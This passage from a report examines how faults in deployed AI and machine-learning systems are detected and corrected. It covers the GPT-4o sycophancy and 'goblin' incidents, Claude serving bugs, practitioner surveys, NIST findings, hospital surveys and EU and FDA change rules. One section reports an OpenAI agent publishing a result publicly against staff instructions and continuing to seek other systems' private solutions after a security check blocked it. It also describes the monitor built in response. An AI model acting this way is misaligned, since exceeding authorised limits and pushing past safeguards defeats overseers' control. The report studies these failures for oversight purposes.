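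OpenAI then decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also began to measure sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials on live traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the test results, they may overstate the improvement, because training could have taught the model to be sycophantic in ways the method doesn't detect.

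### A harmless habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious fault that took longer to correct. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits showed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't look especially alarming, and its cause remained unknown for months.

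The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found it concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. In 76% of the datasets checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful style had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

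The mentions of goblins also spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers mentioned goblins more often, some of the model's answers became training examples, and training on them made the mentions even more common. The company retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool to curb that model's mentions of goblins.

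The November measurement detected a small change, but OpenAI mistakenly left it unexplained because it did no harm. In a system that trains on its own output, a harmless change can be the first sign of a faulty reward. A monitor that raises alarms only for harmful shifts would not have flagged it either.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's Claude models can get worse even when nobody retrains them. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs them.

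| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

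The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

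Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the faults overlapped. They produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports contradicted each other and didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

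Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a 500-question test. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, the score would drop by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the test's standard error of about 1.8 points. Anthropic also wasn't running its evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the misrouting occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

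The token fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and that bug then began to affect answers. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

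Afterwards, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This test is easy to run and precise, but it only catches a fault that engineers already know about.

### Claude Code gets worse in 2026

In spring 2026 Claude Code's answers deteriorated again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes this to three changes:

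- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude increasingly lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
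- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning level after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter delays. It judged the trade-off worthwhile, but many users disagreed. No monitor could have settled the disagreement, because it was about how much quality to give up for speed.

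The deletion bug is a better test of automatic checks. It passed several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, so finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

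The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company immediately withdrew the limits. It now plans to run such evaluations for every change to the prompt and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

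Outsiders measured the decline before Anthropic explained it. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. The first change Anthropic lists came two months after that, so either she dated the start too early or the company's account is incomplete. A researcher also warned that some widely shared benchmark results weren't comparable because they came from different sets of tests.

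Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected. Tests that query an API to detect changes in a language-model service would therefore have found nothing while the product built on the API got worse. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes one who accused the company of pretending that nothing was wrong.

### Pausing an agent and bringing it back

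OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things its users hadn't authorised. In one case it published a result on a public website, although staff had told it to post only to an internal channel. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and continued after a security check blocked it.

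OpenAI's evaluations before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour. They were designed for models that work on shorter tasks, and a long task gives a model many more opportunities to misbehave. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one is about 5% over 50 steps and 86% over 2,000. Earlier models also usually stopped when they met an obstacle, whereas this one often kept trying.

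The company paused internal access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. At the hypothetical lender, an agent might have permission to read customers' records and to send emails, but emailing one customer's record to another would be a leak. When OpenAI's monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

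To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the missed ones as low in severity, but it gave no numbers. The model also may not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so the safeguards may not be the reason for a run without incident.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the account appeared, and reported no serious circumvention in that time. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt users less often, but it doesn't publish the monitor's false alarm rate. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but the pause couldn't undo the fact that other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work.

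### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | Where the deviation lay | First noticed by | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Training goal | Testers, then users | Rollback by staff | 3 days to recognise, about 2 more to correct |
| Goblins | Training goal | Users and staff | Changes to training by staff | About 4 months after the first check |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Serving software | Users | Repair by staff | About 3 weeks to open an investigation, about 1 more to begin the repair |
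| Claude, corrupted output | Serving software | Users | Rollback by staff | 8 days |
| Claude, token selection | Serving software | Users | Rollback by staff | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Goal (speed over quality) | Users | Reversal by staff | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Software around the model | Users | Repair by staff | 15 days |
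| Claude Code, word limits | Instructions to the model | An evaluation prompted by users' complaints | Reversal by staff | 4 days |
| Long-running agent | The model | Not disclosed | Pause by staff; a monitor can now pause sessions | Not disclosed |

Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, OpenAI's written goal for GPT-4o was sound, but the reward used in training favored a different one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the deployed model's goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

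Software didn't correct any of these deviations by itself, and an automatic measurement clearly detected the problem first in only one case. But these reports don't show how often automatic monitors work, because faults that software corrects silently may never be reported. For example, a company might have 100 faults in a year, of which its software silently corrects 95 and users notice the other five. Another might have 100 faults and no working monitors, but only five bad enough to cause public complaints. Each company might publish five post-mortems, and users would have noticed the fault first in all ten.

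Companies rarely publish the faults they fix quietly. Anthropic writes that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, and its post-mortem mentions the token fault of December 2024 only because its workaround mattered later. Most users see much less detail. When some of OpenAI's services slowed or worsened on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially stated only that the company was investigating a potential issue, without giving the cause or indicating whether a person or a monitor had reported the problem.

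The post-mortems are much better evidence of how faults arise and why tests miss them than of how often automatic monitoring succeeds. To estimate that success rate, outsiders would need a complete log from at least one company, including false alarms, faults the monitors missed and corrections no user noticed.

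## Surveys of practice and the rules on changing a deployed system

Post-mortems of chatbot faults cover cases bad enough for customers to notice. Interviews and surveys can cover more ordinary ones, because researchers ask the people who run deployed systems what they do in a normal week. European and American rules also limit what those people can do by determining which changes need a new assessment.

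### Alarms that engineers ignore

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. Many had set up alerts on every input and output of a model, so some alerts went off even when the model was working well. One engineer said that people typically ignore most alerts, that 90% needed no immediate response, and that he or she could remember only one night in years when an alert had justified getting out of bed.

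Another engineer's team put two people on each shift because newcomers couldn't tell which alerts mattered. The company was building a tool that learns which alerts staff have acted on and plays down the rest. If tired engineers have been ignoring some real faults, such a tool could learn to hide those faults.

None of the 18 engineers had found alert thresholds that caught real drops in performance without constant false alarms, and one said that nobody knows where to set them. Late labels made this harder. An engineer in finance got feedback at least two weeks late and sometimes got none. Another engineer had spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand.

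In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) report similar complaints from 13 practitioners. One had worked on an app that people used more at weekends, and wanted to know how a monitor could distinguish this weekly cycle from a real anomaly.

### What engineers let software do

The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One team retrained daily because a daily job was simple to run. Another started a new training run as soon as the last one finished, every three to four hours.

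Several engineers said that frequent retraining had solved the problem of slow drift. That is plausible for a recommendation system, which receives click data within seconds, but not for the hypothetical lender, whose outcomes arrive a year late.

The practitioners in the other study wanted a monitor to give people clear suggestions and let them decide whether to retrain, rather than start retraining by itself. But they also wanted to automate the search for errors, which people had previously done by hand.

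These two attitudes are compatible, because retraining every night requires no judgement about what has gone wrong, while retraining after an alarm makes sense only if the alarm is real and new data will help. Engineers who ignore most of their alerts have good reason not to let the same alerts change a model. In Dasari's experiments, fixed schedules often beat drift detectors, which suggests that this caution has some basis.

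All 13 practitioners counted performance and data drift as part of monitoring, but only five emphasised fairness, bias and model versions. They regarded fairness checks as good to have, and said that demand for them came mainly from regulation, especially at big banks.

Neither study can show how common these habits are. Some of the 13 practitioners were building monitoring tools themselves, and the group averaged under three years' experience in the field. Shankar and colleagues recruited their 18 engineers through professional networks and online groups. A later version of their study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview. The researchers are therefore less likely to have missed a common complaint among engineers like these, but a sample of 18 is too small to show what share of companies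 ignore their alarms.

### What monitoring experts say is missing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gathered more recent and much broader evidence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. Participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report gives a total of over 250 people, but its attendance figures add up to 216.

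It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently;
- human factors, including how people use the system and how good its outputs are for them;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws and policies;
- large-scale impacts on people.

Detecting drift was one of the functionality barriers. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for triggering a review. One asked how quicker interventions would affect the measurement of drift, which matters for any self-adjusting system. If the lender's software retrained the risk model every week, a difference between this week's predictions and last week's could come from changes in the applicants, the retraining, or both.

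Scattered logs were one of the barriers in the operations category. Suppose the lender's document reader runs on a supplier's servers, its risk model runs on the lender's own servers, and the approval rule runs inside its loan software. An engineer investigating one refusal would have to match three sets of records, which might use different clocks and customer numbers. A data-oriented architecture would solve this for the lender's own systems, but the supplier might not agree to share its records.

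Participants also said they lacked standards to monitor against, and that it was often unclear what to measure. Existing databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, so their counts are hard to compare. Even a team that detects a problem may not know how to respond. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents. These questions are as much about authority as about technology, because a policy engine can choose a corrective action only if somebody has decided which actions it may take.

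Rao and colleagues' methods limit what their findings can show. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into categories, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The team labelled each problem as a gap (a neglected area), a barrier (a known obstacle) or an open question, and acknowledges that these labels overlap. To draft the categories, it asked three language models to classify paper abstracts and told them that about six categories should be enough. Staff and workshop participants then revised the draft, but the number of categories, six, still partly reflects that initial choice.

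This method is good for identifying problems and giving them common names, but it can't measure how many organisations have each problem or how much harm results. A topic might get many quotations because it is serious, or because the organisers asked about it. They asked participants directly for gaps and barriers, so a long list of both was likely. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, twice as many as described themselves as deployers or distributors. People could choose several roles.

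Internal company figures would fill part of the gap. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri list measures such as how often a team retrains its models, how often it rolls them back and how long recovery takes.

### How many hospitals check their models

Large surveys of monitoring are rare, but one covers American hospitals. In the January 2025 issue of *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 acute care hospitals. According to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*, 65% used predictive models, 61% checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

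That headline is probably misleading. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers what appears to be the same 2023 survey, with the same number of hospitals, and a follow-up. It separates hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few.

| Check, among hospitals that use predictive models | All or most models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
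|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The 44% figure for bias matches the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so most hospitals had checked at least a few. By 2024, more hospitals were checking thoroughly, but the share that checked any models had hardly changed.

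In 2024, a further 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring after launch. That leaves about 3% to 5%, depending on the check, that said they didn't do it. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health software, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, any alarms may not reach someone who can act on them.

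Even the positive answers are weak evidence of good monitoring. A hospital could count a single comparison of predictions and outcomes, made a month after launch, as evaluation. The answers don't show how often hospitals checked, what they found or whether they changed anything. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for differences such as size and ownership, but hospitals with better monitoring may still have been more willing to reply.

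A hospital's resources seem to affect whether it checks its models. Nong's team found that local checks were more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons for not checking, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their records software supplier. A hospital may be able to switch such a model off or change its alert threshold, but it will often have to wait for the supplier to retrain it.

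### The EU's rules on changing a system

The main duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. Before releasing such a system, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A lender that builds a risk model for its own use counts as the provider.

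Article 15 requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The lender has such a loop because it gets no repayment records from the people its model refuses. Approving a small random sample of applicants would be one way to meet the duty.

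Article 43(4) of the Act also requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". In the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, under Article 43(4), changes to the system and its performance aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

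Suppose the lender states in its documentation that it will retrain the risk model every January on the latest complete outcomes, and will release the new version only if it passes specified tests of accuracy and fairness. Each retraining is then a planned change. If the lender decides in June to start using applicants' shopping records, it must determine whether this affects compliance, and may need a new assessment. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment would involve paperwork and testing but no outside inspector.

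The definition covers changes to the system, so a model that gets worse only because its applicants have changed hasn't been modified. Article 72 covers that case by requiring providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The Act defines the purpose of this post-market monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The law thus calls for quick repairs but can require a new assessment after an unplanned one. The definition also leaves unclear whether a change that improves compliance counts as a change that "affected" it. If the lender's reader starts to miss overtime and an unplanned repair restores its accuracy to the required level, the repair has affected compliance in the ordinary sense of the word. A cautious lawyer might recommend a new assessment even though the repair only restores what the first one approved.

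#### The dates as amended in 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, the Act's requirements, including post-market monitoring, will move into separate rules that should also apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

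The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. The date may differ from that of the design requirements because Article 72, which sets the monitoring duty, is in a different chapter of the Act. Until the authorities settle the point, makers of those products can't safely assume that monitoring was postponed along with the other requirements.

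### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

American law handles the same problem with a predetermined change control plan. Makers of medical devices normally need approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a device, and again before they make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a plan of future changes along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

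The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI describes three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, including whether software or people will carry them out.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the scores a new version must reach.
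- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The last part is a sensible response to entanglement.

A hypothetical device sounds an alarm when an adult in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model on new recordings from the same kinds of sensor to reduce false alarms. A new version must catch at least 90% of cases, both overall and in each listed group of patients. If a retrained version halves the false alarms and catches 92% of cases in every group, the maker can release it. If it catches only 85% of cases in patients over 80, the maker cannot release it under the plan, no matter how much its average performance has improved.

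Suppose the maker finds that the retrained model can predict instability an hour before it begins. The plan doesn't cover this, because an early warning is a new claim about what the device does, and doctors might treat patients who still look well. The maker would have to apply to the FDA again. It would also have to apply again to have the device used on children, even if it works well for them.

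### Planned changes and unforeseen causes

Both sets of rules favour changes described in advance. AutoAI aims for systems that also respond to causes nobody predicted, but these systems can't describe in advance repairs they haven't yet invented.

The rules have good reasons behind them. An assessor can examine a planned change and its test before anyone depends on the result. A fixed test also stops a system from choosing whichever measure makes its repair look successful. The Who&When results show that automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. Writing a plan also forces a company to decide who may do what after an alarm, which NIST's workshop participants said was missing.

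The case for more freedom to change a deployed system starts with faults that nobody planned for. Anthropic had no plan for a removed workaround exposing a second bug, and a museum's plan for its queue model was unlikely to include a pandemic. Waiting also does harm, because another 10,000 applicants go through the faulty reader every month that the lender spends on a new assessment. Rules that apply only to changes can make it look safe to leave a system alone, but EuroSCORE became badly wrong over ten years even though nobody changed it.

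A list of permitted changes can even lead a system to make the wrong one. If the lender's plan allows automatic retraining but doesn't mention repairs to the payslip reader, a policy engine responding to the payslip fault could legally retrain the risk model on misread incomes.

The plan can avoid part of this conflict by specifying responses to failures instead of their causes. Nobody can list every way the reader might fail, but the lender can write down what its software will do whenever an audit finds that the reader misread more than 10% of payslips. The software could stop all automatic updates, return to the last approved combination of reader, model and cut-off, or send the affected applications to staff. None of these responses requires knowing why the reader failed, and an assessor can check each one in advance, much as engineers verify the fallback controller in a Simplex architecture.

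Such responses give the lender time but may not solve the problem. An old version of the reader would misread the new payslips too. If staff took 15 minutes over each application, 10,000 a month would keep about 16 people busy full time. The lender would therefore want to refer only the customers of the payroll firm concerned, and to do that it would have to find the cause. Someone would still need to write the permanent repair, test it on the whole pipeline and decide whether the law requires a new assessment.

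Regulators could speed up that last step for repairs that only restore an approved level of performance, provided that the test was set beforehand and used fresh data. This would help with the document reader but make little difference for the risk model, whose repairs take a year to verify regardless of the rules.
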